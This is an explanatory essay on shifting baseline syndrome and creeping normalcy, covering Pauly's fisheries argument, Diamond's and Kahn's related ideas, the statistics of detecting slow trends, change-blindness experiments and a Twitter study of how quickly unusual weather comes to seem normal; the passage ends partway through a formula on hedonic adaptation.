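# Shifting baseline syndrome and creeping normalcy: how gradual decline comes to seem normal

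## Shifting baselines, creeping normalcy and landscape amnesia: meanings and origins

Shifting baseline syndrome is a gradual change in what people accept as normal, so that they stop counting earlier losses. The baseline is the past or assumed state against which they judge the present. Daniel Pauly, a fisheries biologist at the University of British Columbia, named the syndrome in 1995 in a one-page essay, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". About ten years later, the geographer Jared Diamond brought two related terms, creeping normalcy and landscape amnesia, to a wide readership. All three terms describe a long decline that people take to be normal, but they offer different explanations, which require different evidence.

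In *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* (2017), an interview by the ocean conservation group Oceana, Pauly recalled that a journal editor had a page to fill because another contributor had failed to deliver, so he wrote the essay quickly, from what was in his head at the time. By March 2023 other publications had cited it 1,560 times, according to *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023).

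### Pauly's argument

Pauly, a fisheries scientist, argued that people in his profession take the size and species make-up of stocks at the start of their careers as the baseline for measuring later change. By the time the next generation begins work, the stocks have fallen further, and the new scientists take that lower level as their baseline. Over several generations, the profession gets used to the disappearance of species and sets recovery targets too low.

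Suppose a stock loses 30 per cent of its fish during each scientist's career, and four careers follow one another without overlap. At the end, 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent, of the original stock remains. About three quarters of the fish have gone, yet no scientist has recorded a loss of more than 30 per cent. This can happen even when everyone has a good memory and keeps careful records, because each scientist's measurements begin where the predecessor's ended.

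Older testimony could carry knowledge from one generation to the next, and the "anecdotes" of Pauly's title are testimony of this kind. His example came from the grandfather of a colleague, Villy Christensen. In the 1920s the grandfather set mackerel nets in the Kattegat, the sea between Denmark and Sweden, and was annoyed when bluefin tuna got tangled in them, because there was no market for tuna. Pauly held that this observation was as factual as a temperature reading, and that it mattered to anyone studying bluefin, which had since withdrawn from most of the region. Fisheries science had no procedure for using it. He repeated the complaint to Oceana in 2017, saying that astronomers will use a star's position recorded in an old Sumerian or Chinese document, while fisheries scientists dismiss a record of a fish bigger than any caught today.

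The complaint is fair up to a point. A fisherman's story of tuna in his nets is good evidence that tuna were there, but much weaker evidence of how many, since people remember the remarkable catch and forget the empty days. Pauly's essay also gave no data on what scientists of different ages considered normal. He was describing a problem in his own field, and other researchers had to test his claim later.

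### Earlier and parallel statements

A similar idea was in print ninety years earlier. In 1903 H. C. Dannevig, who superintended fisheries investigations in Australia, reported how fishers answered when asked whether the supply of Murray cod, a large river fish, was the same as before or falling off. Alleway and colleagues quote his remark on the "remarkable evenness in the gradual change of opinion from the younger to the older" and present him as a forerunner. He did find the pattern of answers by age that later researchers would look for, but he took it as clear evidence of how the supply of cod was drifting and did not ask what would happen once the older men had stopped fishing.

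Some accounts trace the concept to *Design with Nature* (1969), by the landscape architect Ian McHarg, but the case for this is thin. According to the page-by-page notes in Rollins College's *The Ecological Planning Method*, McHarg's chapter on values contrasts North America before people arrived with what European settlers made of it. Turner, in *Landscape architecture, Ian McHarg and green environmental ethics*, summarises the same chapter as arguing that native religions kept people in balance with the land, while the settlers' reading of Genesis licensed them to ransack it. The chapter therefore compares two landscapes and two sets of values, but a theory of shifting baselines also needs the claim that people living in the later landscape have lost sight of the earlier one.

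The naturalist Robert Michael Pyle came closer to the idea of shifting baselines in 1993, when he coined the phrase "extinction of experience" in his book *The Thunder Tree*, as the Nature Institute's *"Extinction of Experience"?* notes. Ecologists now use the phrase for the progressive loss of direct contact between people and nature. It describes a possible cause of shifting baselines more than the shift itself, since someone who never visits a wood has no memory of its condition to compare with its later state. In *Shifting baseline syndrome*, the ecologists Soga and Gaston (2018) treat it as one of three drivers, alongside missing historical data and fading knowledge of natural history.

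### Children in Houston

The psychologist Peter Kahn reached a similar idea in the same year as Pauly, by studying children. Kahn and Friedman (1995), in *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community*, interviewed 72 pupils from the first, third and fifth grades in a poor part of Houston, Texas. According to Kahn's later *Environmental Amnesia*, two thirds of the children said they knew about air and water pollution, and they could often explain both well. Only one third thought that Houston had either, yet people could smell the city's refineries on many days, and its bayous carried sewage. The University of Washington's *What counts as nature* (2017) adds that some children could name other cities as polluted.

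Kahn's explanation is that people can recognise pollution only by comparing it with something cleaner, which these children had little experience of. His term "environmental generational amnesia" came from this work and was in the title of a book chapter by 2002. *Environmental Generational Amnesia* (Kahn, 2026) gives the current definition, which is that each generation forms its idea of a normal natural world from the environment of its childhood, so as the damage grows, each generation takes a poorer world for granted.

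The Houston result supports the claim about comparison better than the claim about generations. Kahn and Friedman interviewed one age group at one time. They did not interview parents or grandparents, whose standards might have been higher, or measure what the children would have called normal air. Six- to eleven-year-olds may also learn about pollution at school as something that happens elsewhere, which would produce the same gap without any inherited baseline. Kahn found a puzzle in the study and a plausible answer to it, but the generational claim depends on later work.

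Kahn now insists that his idea differs from the others. In *Reflections on: The Importance of Children Interacting with Big Nature* (2026), he argues that Pauly and Diamond both leave room for historical records to correct people's baselines, whereas a standard formed in early childhood lies deeper. Children build their understanding from what surrounds them, as the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget held, and if the surroundings are poor, that understanding will be coherent but wrong. Kahn said in the University of Washington's *World gets bleaker for our children, contends psychologist* that an adult may learn that the baseline is false and still not feel it. An archive of old catches is a large part of the cure if Pauly is right, but if Kahn is right, people can read it and remain content with the sea they know.

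### Diamond's two terms

Diamond instead asked why whole societies fail to deal with problems that go on to ruin them. He sorted the failures into four kinds: a society may not anticipate a problem, may not perceive it when it arrives, may not try to solve it, or may try without success. He put creeping normalcy in the second kind, along with problems that nobody could have seen, such as the exhaustion of soil nutrients before chemists could measure them, and problems hidden from managers who live too far away.

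In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, a 2003 talk, Diamond credited the phrase "creeping normalcy" to politicians, though he named none. He said they use it for "slow trends concealed within noisy fluctuations". His main example was global warming. One summer may be three degrees warmer than the last and a later one four degrees cooler, which makes an average rise of a small fraction of a degree per year very hard to detect. The same can happen with an economy, a school system or road traffic. Each year is only slightly worse than the one before, so people's standard of what is normal gradually drops, almost unnoticed. Decades may pass before anyone realises that things used to be much better.

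There are two claims here, that fluctuation hides the trend and that people's standard of what is normal shifts with the trend. The second does not follow from the first. A farmer who cannot tell this summer from last summer might still compare it with the summers of his boyhood, and the difference over forty years could be obvious even though no yearly change was. The standard shifts only if people compare the present with recent years alone.

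In chapter 14 of *Collapse* (2005), Diamond uses a separate term, landscape amnesia, for forgetting how different the surroundings looked fifty years ago because they changed so little from one year to the next. As a teenager, he spent the summers of 1953 and 1956 in Montana's Big Hole Basin, and he remembered a band of snow on the mountaintops all around the basin, even in midsummer. When he next saw the basin in 1998, the band was almost gone, and in 2001 and 2003 it melted completely. Friends who had lived in Montana throughout were less aware of the change than he was. Diamond suggests that they had unknowingly compared each year's snow with that of the previous few years, while he compared it with what he remembered from the 1950s.

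Diamond's story illustrates the idea well but is a weak test of it. It compares one man's vivid memory of two summers with an impression of what his friends noticed, and Diamond gives no snow records for those years. The two summers may have had more snow cover than usual. The story does offer a definite mechanism, in which a person's sense of normal comes from a short stretch of past experience, or reference window, that moves forward as time passes.

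### How the terms differ, and how writers use them

The three ideas differ in who can still notice the loss. In Pauly's account, the older generation can, because they saw the sea when it held more fish, but they retire and their successors do not treat their recollections as data. In landscape amnesia, long-term residents miss the change, while someone who has been away sees it at once. Creeping normalcy, so far as it depends on fluctuation, affects old and young alike, because anyone who judges by the last few seasons will be misled and it takes a long series of measurements to reveal the trend. Pauly's mechanism also has no equivalent of the moment of sudden realisation that Diamond describes, because the people who might have had it are gone by then.

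Few writers keep to these distinctions. Diamond attributed his friends' lapse to "creeping normalcy or landscape amnesia", as if the terms were interchangeable. When he applied landscape amnesia to the felling of Easter Island's last palm, he included children who could not picture the forest their parents described, which is Pauly's mechanism. Soga and Gaston treated Kahn's term as the psychologists' name for shifting baseline syndrome, and their later review, *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2024), treats the two as one concept. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, a paper on Scottish wildlife, includes both generational and personal amnesia in the syndrome. In generational amnesia, younger and older people perceive change differently; in personal amnesia, an individual's own perception of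 change does not match what happened. Field researchers have devised tests to separate them.

Soga and Gaston's definition, the most widely used, describes the syndrome as a gradual change in the state of nature that people will accept as normal, caused by a lack of "experience, memory and/or knowledge" of past conditions. Newcomers lack experience of those conditions, residents may have forgotten them, and anyone may lack knowledge of them. This broad definition suits a review that has to gather scattered research, but it also makes it easy to cite evidence for one mechanism as though it supported the others. For example, a survey in which young fishers report less decline than old ones is relevant to the replacement of observers, but it provides little evidence about whether the old fishers have forgotten anything.

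George Monbiot, the environmental journalist interviewed with Pauly, has applied the idea to politics. He told Oceana that people accept despotism and the erosion of democracy because "you normalize whatever surrounds you". He rightly called this use an analogy and a metaphor. Separate evidence would be needed to show that people's political standards shift in the way their ecological ones are supposed to.

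### A change in the world and a change in the standard

The word "baseline" is also ambiguous. Oregon State University's *The "Shifting Baseline Syndrome" Concept Can Apply to Ecosystem Process Rates* uses it for the state of ecosystems, which is shifting while the climate becomes less predictable, whereas Kahn uses it for people's shifting standard of what they consider the environment. Alleway and colleagues distinguish ecological from cognitive baselines and note that both can vary over time.

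The syndrome requires a change in both the environment and the standard people judge it by. If fish decline and the standard stays the same, people see a loss and may complain about it. If the standard falls while fish numbers hold steady, people have become easier to please, but there is no decline for them to overlook. This is why Soga and Gaston class environmental degradation as a condition of the syndrome rather than a cause. Establishing the syndrome therefore requires some evidence of both what happened to the fish and what people regard as normal, so a catch record or an opinion survey alone is not enough. In principle, the process can also run upwards. Where nature is recovering, newcomers may take the richer state for granted, which some ecologists call "lifting baselines".

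Sometimes a standard should change. An engineer who sizes a drain for the rainfall of 1950, when rainfall has since increased, should update the baseline. Every comparison also needs a starting point. Pauly began his own reconstruction of world fish catches at 1950, and he conceded to Oceana that the choice of date will always be arbitrary. Alleway and colleagues use the word "syndrome" only for a pattern of failure in which people keep setting the starting point by their own experience, or that of their immediate predecessors, and discount whatever came before.

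### The boiling frog

Popular accounts of these ideas usually include the story of a frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in a slowly heated pan until it boils, though real frogs mostly do not behave this way. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that a frog whose brain he had removed stayed in slowly heated water, while an intact frog tried to get out at about 25 °C. A few experimenters in the 1870s reported that intact frogs stayed put if the water warmed slowly enough, at around a fifth of a degree per minute, and the legend probably comes partly from their reports. The zoologist Victor Hutchison rejected the legend in 2002, explaining that as the water warms by about one degree a minute, the frog becomes more and more active and leaves if the container allows.

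The image of the boiling frog probably survives because it combines gradual change and fatal inaction in a picture that listeners grasp at once, and speakers who learn that the zoology is wrong can still keep the moral. Even if the zoology were right, it would be a poor model of shifting baselines. Hot water hurts the frog whether or not it remembers cold water. A thin shoal of herring causes no such pain, and people recognise that it is thin only if they know, or have heard, what a thick one was like.

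### Four processes

These terms cover four processes that can be studied separately. Detection depends on whether a trend stands out from the variation around it. In updating, a person's standard moves towards recent experience. In forgetting, knowledge of the earlier state is lost, either within one lifetime or between generations. Acceptance means coming to treat the present state as tolerable. These processes often occur together, but one does not always lead to the next. An angler may remember that the river held more trout when he was young, yet no longer mind. His granddaughter, who has never heard about those trout, may still object to the river's present state.

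## How year-to-year variation hides a slow trend

A decline can go unnoticed even while people still remember how things were. Each year's catch or temperature reflects a small step in the long-term trend plus that year's random variation, which is often much larger. Even an observer who forgets nothing needs time to tell the two apart, and elementary statistics shows how much.

### How long a trend takes to show

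Suppose that a quantity changes in a straight line by an amount b each year, and that chance also moves each year's value above or below the line, typically by an amount s (the standard deviation). One year's luck has no bearing on the next year's. Someone who fits a line to n years of records gets an estimate of the trend, and chance will have pushed that estimate some way from the truth. The usual size of this error, called the standard error, is about s × √(12/n³). By convention, scientists accept a trend as real once it reaches about twice its standard error. Setting b equal to twice that expression and squaring both sides gives

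n³ = 48 s²/b²

*Quantifying the Lead Time Required for a Linear Trend to Emerge* (Li, Thompson and colleagues, 2017) derives the same rule for climate records of at least about 15 years, in the form n ≈ 3.6 × (s/b)^(2/3). The rule depends on the cube of the number of years because extra years both add observations and give the trend longer to build up.

If a fish stock loses 1 per cent of its original level each year, with yearly noise of 10 per cent, the decline takes about 17 years to detect. Here n is the number of years, and n³ = 48 × (10/1)² = 4,800. By then, the stock has lost about 17 per cent of its original level. If it loses only half a per cent a year, detection takes about 27 years.

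| Loss per year | Yearly noise | Years until the trend shows | Share lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 11 | 21% |
| 1% | 10% | 17 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 27 | 13% |
| 1% | 20% | 27 | 27% |

With careful records, a slower decline takes longer to detect, but less of the stock has gone by then. Greater year-to-year variation makes the undetected loss larger. The common idea that the slowest declines do the most damage before anyone notices is true only if people lose track of the starting point during the longer wait.

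Seventeen years is also an optimistic estimate, because when the true trend is exactly twice its standard error, the fitted trend has only an even chance of passing the test. An observer who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the decline needs about 21 years.

People without records do much worse if they compare each year with the last. The difference between two years includes the random variation of both, so its standard deviation is about 14 per cent, while the expected fall is 1 per cent. This year's stock will be smaller than last year's about 53 times in 100, and an observer who makes only this comparison will be no better at detecting the decline after thirty years. Comparing each year with the average of the previous five is little better. The expected gap is 3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 11 per cent, and it never grows because the five-year period moves forward each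 year. Diamond supposed that his Montana friends had judged the mountain snow this way. Someone who accurately remembers one particular year from the distant past does better because the gap widens every year, but it takes about 28 years to reach twice the standard deviation.

### What real records add

The formula assumes perfect records, but real records contain errors. Leroy, Anderson and Ohring (2008), in *Climate Signal Detection Times and Constraints on Climate Benchmark Accuracy Requirements*, point out that measurement uncertainty obscures a trend just as natural variation does. If the fish counts have random errors of 10 per cent, on top of natural variation of the same size, the wait in the example rises from 17 years to 21. A counting method that gradually changes is worse, because it can cancel a real trend or create a false one. Diamond thought that the medieval Greenlanders,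 who had no thermometers, had trouble recognising that their climate was getting colder.

The formula also treats each year's departure from the trend line as independent, but good and bad years often come in runs, as when one strong generation of young fish raises catches for several seasons. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, showed that such persistence, like greater variability, lengthens the time needed to detect a trend. Li and colleagues give a fuller version of the formula that allows for persistence. If half of each year's departure carries over into the next year, the time needed rises from 17 years to about 26.

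Someone who watches only one river, however closely, is badly placed to detect a slow trend. Observers can shorten the wait by watching more rivers. Averaging four rivers whose fluctuations are unrelated halves the noise and cuts the wait to about 11 years. The gain is usually smaller in practice because neighbouring rivers tend to share the same weather.

Li and colleagues tested their fuller rule on 30 runs of a climate model that differed only in their natural fluctuations. For winters near London, counting from 1970, the rule gave a wait of 41 years. The model's warming there was about 0.02 °C a year, and winters varied with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C. (The short formula gives 35 years with these rounded figures, but 41 with a warming of 0.016 °C, which also rounds to 0.02.) The wait was longer in central Siberia, where winters vary about three times as much as in London, and shorter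 near Jakarta, where they vary a third as much.

For animals, the best evidence comes from White (2019), *Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends*, which used 822 vertebrate population records, each at least 35 years long. White cut each record into every possible shorter run of consecutive years, then found how long the runs had to be for 80 per cent of them to show a statistically significant trend. The average was 15.9 years. Some 72 per cent of the populations needed at least 10 years, and 30.7 per cent needed at least 20. The average mostly reflects birds, which made up 747 of the 822 records. Bony fish typically needed more than 20 years. That is a large part of a scientific career, the unit of time Pauly used in his argument, so a fisheries scientist might not establish a decline until middle age, even with sound methods.

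Year-to-year variation does not hide every decline. White cites a study of red-tailed tropicbirds in Hawaii that always had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the population over ten years. Declines that large show up in time for people to respond, if someone is counting the population.

### Gradual change in plain view

People also miss gradual changes when there is no noise at all. Change blindness is the failure to notice a large change in a scene. Until 2000, psychologists had produced it only by hiding the change behind an interruption, such as a blink, a film cut or a blank screen. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, tested gradual changes without an interruption. Their participants knew that something in each photograph would change and were searching for it. They located 64 per cent of the changes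 when an object such as a chimney faded in or out over 12 seconds, and 31 per cent when an object gradually changed colour. Some of these successes were luck, since people who saw only one version of each picture guessed the change correctly 16 and 20 per cent of the time, respectively. When the same changes happened instantly, another group found 97 per cent of the added or removed objects and 92 per cent of the colour changes.

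An interruption even helped people notice changes in colour. Participants who saw the original picture, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered picture, found 41 per cent of the colour changes. Simons and colleagues suggest that people watching a continuous scene expect any change to catch their eye, so they do not try to memorise what they see. One participant in a pilot study realised that this was not working, so she studied the picture at the start, shut her eyes, and opened them again at the end. Diamond's long absence from Montana helped him notice change in much the same way.

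Viewers do far worse when they have no particular change to look for. In *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024), 417 people watched a 20-second video in which a large central area, such as the floor of a room, changed colour over 16 seconds. The instructions warned them that things might change, yet 96.6 per cent did not report this change. Immediately after the video, viewers remembered the latest colour fairly precisely, but a busy cartoon shown at that moment seemed to erase this memory. The coarse memory that remained fitted the first, middle and last colours about equally well and ruled out only a very different one. The difference between the two kinds of memory was statistically clear in the first experiment but weaker in the second. If it holds, viewers could not have found the change by searching their memories, because the memory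 that lasted was too coarse.

People's memory of a scene can also shift as the scene gradually changes. In *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, Hollingworth and Henderson (2004) rotated a scene one degree at a time, and participants often mistook a considerably different view for the original. People who had missed the whole rotation reliably noticed when the scene returned to the original view in a single step.

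In *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, Frey and Whitney (2026) measured how far perception lags behind gradual change. They showed each participant a cartoon couch that slowly changed hue for up to 40 seconds, then asked for its colour. In the experiment that first asked whether people had noticed the change, 78 per cent had not. Participants' answers were biased towards colours the couch had shown earlier, and the longer the change had lasted, the further back the bias reached. After 40 seconds, people typically chose the colour shown about 13 seconds earlier in one experiment and 27 seconds earlier in another. Frey and Whitney think the visual system blends what a person saw recently into what they see now, which keeps objects looking stable and so hides slow change. When the couch suddenly turned into a boat of the same colour just before the question, the average error fell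 by about two thirds, as expected if the blending applies to one object at a time.

These experiments show that an attentive person can miss a large change simply because it is gradual, but they do not show why people overlook a decline over forty years of fishing. A process that blends roughly the last 20 seconds into perception cannot explain a standard that lags by decades. Nobody watches a river continuously for forty years, and in that time people can take photographs, keep counts and ask their parents. Simons and colleagues also distinguished the changes in their experiments, which viewers could see happening if they looked at the right spot, from natural changes such as growing grass, which are too slow to see and can be noticed only by comparing the present with the past. The experiments do make it plausible that a vague memory of the past would match the present well enough to cause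 no alarm, but testing that over years would require different methods.

### Frozen lakes and temperature graphs

If people miss a slow trend because they struggle to compare the past with the present, a graph should help, though how much seems to depend on what it shows. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) compared graphs of temperature with graphs that recorded only whether a lake had frozen, in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. The idea came partly from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey. The team recounts in *Informing the Boiling Frog* that Grace Liu, then an undergraduate, learned from residents and old newspapers that skating on the lake had declined sharply over the past century and that people missed it.

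The researchers invented a town, Townsville, with cold winters and a lake where people skated. They recruited 799 Americans online and kept 766 after attention checks. Each participant saw one graph covering 1939 to 2019. About half saw the average winter temperature, and the rest saw whether the lake had frozen each winter. The graphs came in 18 pairs, one of each kind. Both graphs in a pair had the same correlation with time, a measure of how consistently the values rise or fall over the years, so neither group saw a clearer trend than the other. Across the pairs, the correlation ranged from a weak 0.1 to a strong 0.7.

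On a scale of 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more (7.3 compared with 6.6), although only the other group had seen temperatures. The result held in a repeat of the experiment. It also held when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures, so the temperature group had probably not just overlooked the rise.

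Liu and colleagues then used records from five real lakes, with 235 participants after exclusions. The ratings were 7.8 for freezing and 6.7 for temperature, a difference of 0.49 standard deviations. Using real records makes the finding more realistic but the comparison less even, because the researchers picked the five lakes with the strongest trends in freezing and used the matching temperature records. The freezing graphs may therefore have shown the clearer trend.

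In a third experiment, the researchers looked for the reason by asking 392 people whether they saw a changepoint, meaning a year that departed markedly from the usual pattern. None of the graphs had one, because the researchers had generated all the data with a constant rate of change. Yet 73 per cent of the people shown the lake graph said they saw a changepoint, compared with 56 per cent of those shown temperatures, and the lake group agreed more closely on the year. People who saw a changepoint also rated the impact of climate change higher.

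To explain the illusion, Liu and colleagues built a model of an ideal reasoner looking for a break in a series. The model starts by treating every year as equally likely to be the break. For each candidate year, it works out how probable the observed data would be if one pattern had held up to that year and another pattern afterwards. Bayes' rule then turns these figures into a probability for each year:

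P(break at year i, given the data) ∝ P(data, given a break at year i) × P(break at year i)

The series seems to have a sudden shift if the probabilities are concentrated in a few years, but no year stands out if they are spread evenly.

The two kinds of data differ in the middle step. For the lake, a pattern is a chance of freezing, with one value before the break and another after it. Suppose a lake that has frozen in 95 winters out of 100 stays open for three winters in a row. The probability of that is about 1 in 8,000 under the old pattern, but 1 in 8 if the chance of freezing has dropped to one half, so a break makes the three winters a thousand times more likely. For temperature, a pattern is an average and a spread around it. Three winters that are each half a standard deviation warmer than the old average are ordinary under the old pattern, and a new, higher average makes them only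 about one and a half times more likely, so the model treats the warmth as normal variation. The contrast is sharpest for a lake that used to freeze almost every year, because a few open winters would not be unusual at a lake that froze only half the time.

Across 30 pairs of simulated series, the model's probabilities were more concentrated for the lake data than for temperature, as people's answers had been. When the researchers set the model's temperature variation far below the real level, its probabilities concentrated on particular years in the temperature data too. This supports the explanation, because apparent breaks emerged once the model allowed for less ordinary variation. However, the model can only estimate where a break is likely to be. It cannot identify a change as steady, although the change was steady in every case. The model explains why people who expect a break find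 one more easily in lake data, but it does not explain why they expect one.

The effect may also arise partly because losing a skating season upsets people more than a warmer average does. In a further test with 200 people, Liu and colleagues replaced the labels "Froze" and "Did not freeze" with "Below 29 °F" and "Above 29 °F". The emotional wording made a difference only when the trend was unclear.

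The lake graph is more striking, but it isn't better evidence. Reducing a series of temperatures to "above" or "below" its midpoint loses roughly a third of the information about a slow trend, and in the fish example it would lengthen the wait from 17 years to about 20. The higher ratings show that people were more impressed, but the experiments don't show which group judged the change more accurately. Liu and colleagues recommend yes-or-no graphs for informing the public, preferably next to the continuous data.

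The participants also saw eighty winters at once, in a task that took about two minutes. Someone who lives by the lake sees one winter a year, and after ten without ice may have stopped expecting any. Liu and colleagues leave for future research the question of whether people would be less likely to get used to a lake that had abruptly stopped freezing.

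## How the sense of what is normal follows recent experience

The American psychologist Harry Helson proposed adaptation-level theory in the 1940s. It is a general account of how people get used to things, such as winters without ice, but it began with how they judge weights. Each person has an adaptation level, a weight that feels neither heavy nor light. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) explains that this level is a kind of average of everything the person has lifted before. Someone who takes a job shifting crates will therefore begin to find shopping bags light. Helson argued that other kinds of experience work the same way. If so, the standard by which people judge a slow decline moves at a definite speed, and we can use simple arithmetic to work out how much of the decline they should feel.

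### A weighted average of the past

Helson's average took no account of time. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, object that last week's fancy dinner surely affects how people judge tonight's more than one they ate a year ago. They describe a widely used version of the theory that gives recent experience more weight. If X is the actual level of something and N is the level that feels normal, then

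N(this year) = α × X(last year) + (1 − α) × N(last year)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the standard moves. If α is 1, people treat last year as normal and ignore everything before it. If α is 0, the standard never moves.

Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate the formula with days instead of years. A salesman who has long sold three encyclopedias a day sells five on Tuesday, twelve on Wednesday, four on Thursday, and five a day from Friday to Sunday. With α at one half, Tuesday's five sales are two above normal, but Friday's five are one below, because Wednesday's twelve sales raised the normal level. By Sunday that level has fallen to 5.25, so five sales are only a quarter of a sale below it.

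Applying the formula repeatedly shows that N is a weighted average of all past years. Last year has weight α, the year before has α(1 − α), the year before that has α(1 − α)², and so on. The average lag, meaning the average age of the experience that goes into N, is 1/α years, or four years when α is one quarter.

### Why a steady trend never feels any larger

Suppose that the temperature rises by b each year, and that the year k years ago has weight wₖ in people's sense of normal, with all the weights adding up to 1. Since the temperature k years ago was lower by b × k,

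N(t) = Σ wₖ × (X(t) − b × k) = X(t) − b × L

where L = Σ wₖ × k is the average lag. The departure from normal that people feel is therefore

X(t) − N(t) = b × L

The right-hand side does not depend on the time t, which is why the gap between the shrinking fish stock and its five-year average never grew. People who judge the climate by such a standard can sense how fast it is warming but not how far it has warmed. If the climate warms by 0.05 °C a year and the standard lags by four years, each year feels 0.2 °C warmer than normal once the trend has run for a few years. After 40 years the climate has warmed by 2 °C, but the latest year still feels only 0.2 °C warmer than normal.

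Yearly variation often hides even the 0.2 °C. Suppose people compare each year with the plain average of the previous seven, which has a lag of four years, and that temperatures vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. The gap between this year and the seven-year average then has a standard deviation of about 0.32 °C. About 27 per cent of years will feel cooler than normal, however long the warming goes on. Longer memories change the result a great deal:

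| What people compare the year with | Average lag | How much warmer it feels after 40 years | Chance that it feels cooler than normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous 7 years | 4 years | 0.2 °C | 27% |
| Previous 20 years | 10.5 years | 0.5 °C | 4% |
| Previous 40 years | 20.5 years | 1.0 °C | under 0.1% |
| The climate before the warming | 40 years | 2.0 °C | almost none |

The rule that a steady trend never feels larger also assumes that people judge what is normal from a fixed number of recent years. If someone instead gives every year of their life equal weight, their sense of normal lags the present by about half their age. Steady warming then feels larger as they grow older, but the perceived change grows only half as fast as the temperature rises.

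If the whole 2 °C arrived in one year instead, people with the seven-year standard would feel all of it at first, and the feeling would fade to nothing over the next seven years. The felt departures would add up to 8 degree-years, the same as 0.2 °C felt for 40 years. The gradual change produces just as much surprise in total, but so little in any one year that ordinary variation can hide it.

### Measuring the window with tweets

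*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) used Twitter, now called X, to study how far back people look when they judge whether the weather is normal. The researchers collected all 2.18 billion tweets that carried a location in the contiguous United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a list of weather words to find the tweets about weather, and checked the sorting by hand on 6,000 tweets. They reasoned that people remark on weather that seems unusual, so the number of weather tweets in a county each week should show how unusual the temperature seemed there.

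The researchers compared later temperatures with the 1981–1990 average for the same county and week of the year. Some counties had warmed since the 1980s and others had cooled, and the change often differed between seasons. This variation let them test whether people remarked less on the same departure from the average where they had experienced it often. Their statistical model accounted for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, fixed differences between counties, each state's usual seasonal pattern, and nationwide changes from year to year.

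The main analysis used a distributed-lag model, which estimates separate effects for present and past conditions. Its inputs were how far a county's temperature departed from the 1980s reference in the current week and over the previous 15 years. If a very cold week raises the number of weather tweets, but equal cold three years ago lowers the number today, then the earlier cold has made the present cold less surprising. Adding the effects gives the response in a place that has had the same cold for, say, one, two or five years.

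In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C below the reference drew extra comment at first. Once the same cold had returned for more than five years in a row, the extra comment was gone. The effect came from departures between two and eight years earlier, which worked against the present one, and those from two to four years earlier mattered most. Moore and colleagues turned the estimates into a formula for the felt normal, in which each of those years has a weight proportional to its estimated effect:

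N(t) = w₂ × X(t − 2) + w₃ × X(t − 3) + … + w₈ × X(t − 8)

This is the moving average derived above, with weights taken from data. The early years have the heaviest weights, and the average lag is a little under five years. Last year has no weight, although it should count most in the simple model. Moore and colleagues counted only years whose effect was opposite to the present year's, and last year's effect was not. The sharp boundary at two years may therefore reflect the estimation method as much as people's memory.

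The evidence for heat is weaker. In the hottest quarter of the data, comments on temperatures 3 °C above normal faded even faster than comments on cold, but the sample was smaller and the estimated effects of past years were imprecise. The researchers also included only hot weeks with a relative humidity above 80 per cent. When they added drier weeks, the immediate effect shrank and the margins of error grew. They suggest that humidity may be what makes heat unpleasant, or that air conditioning in places such as Texas and Arizona weakens the response. The window of two to eight years therefore comes from people's reactions to cold, although the main worry about a warming climate is heat.

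The tweets also cover less than three years, so the five-year figure comes from comparing places and seasons with different weather histories, not from following a county as it got used to its weather. The figure would be misleading if those places differed in some other way that affected how much people tweet about the weather. News organisations wrote fewer than 5 per cent of the weather tweets in a sample, so their tweets alone cannot explain the pattern, but when editors tire of a story, their readers may also have less to talk about.

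A deeper problem is that tweets reflect what people find worth saying. Someone who remembers that winters used to be different may still not bother to mention the fifth unusual one in a row. Moore and colleagues measured how soon people stop remarking on unusual weather. What people privately regard as normal has to be inferred from that, though the inference is reasonable.

### Less remark, but no better mood

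People might stop mentioning the cold because it no longer bothers them. They may have reduced the harm by buying warmer coats or insulating their houses. But they might also dislike the cold as much as ever and have stopped mentioning it only because they now expect it.

Moore and colleagues separated the two by looking at mood. They excluded every tweet that contained a weather word and scored the rest with two programs that rate the emotional tone of language. Unusual cold in cold weather made these tweets more negative, and so did unusual heat in hot, humid weather. The effect showed no sign of shrinking even after five to ten years of the same conditions, long after people had stopped remarking on them. Frances Moore, who led the study, said in UC Davis' *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather* that extreme temperatures "still make people miserable, but they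 stop talking about it".

This is the study's most important result because it shows that silence is poor evidence of contentment. People stopped remarking on the conditions even though they still suffered from them. If their suffering had faded too, the moving standard would be little cause for worry. The study may have missed adaptation that was slow or slight. It rules out mood recovering as quickly as remarks fade, but a partial recovery over decades remains possible.

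Psychologists call the fading of pleasure or distress under constant conditions hedonic adaptation. In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied Helson's theory to happiness and concluded that people are on a "hedonic treadmill", where improvements please them and setbacks hurt them only until they get used to the change. On this view, mood in the Twitter data should have adjusted along with expectations.

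Frederick and Loewenstein explain why it need not. An average pizza still tastes good, although it is no better than the diner expects. They therefore add a constant to the model, where u is how a person feels and f is a function that rises with the gap between the actual level and the normal one:

u = C + f(X − N)

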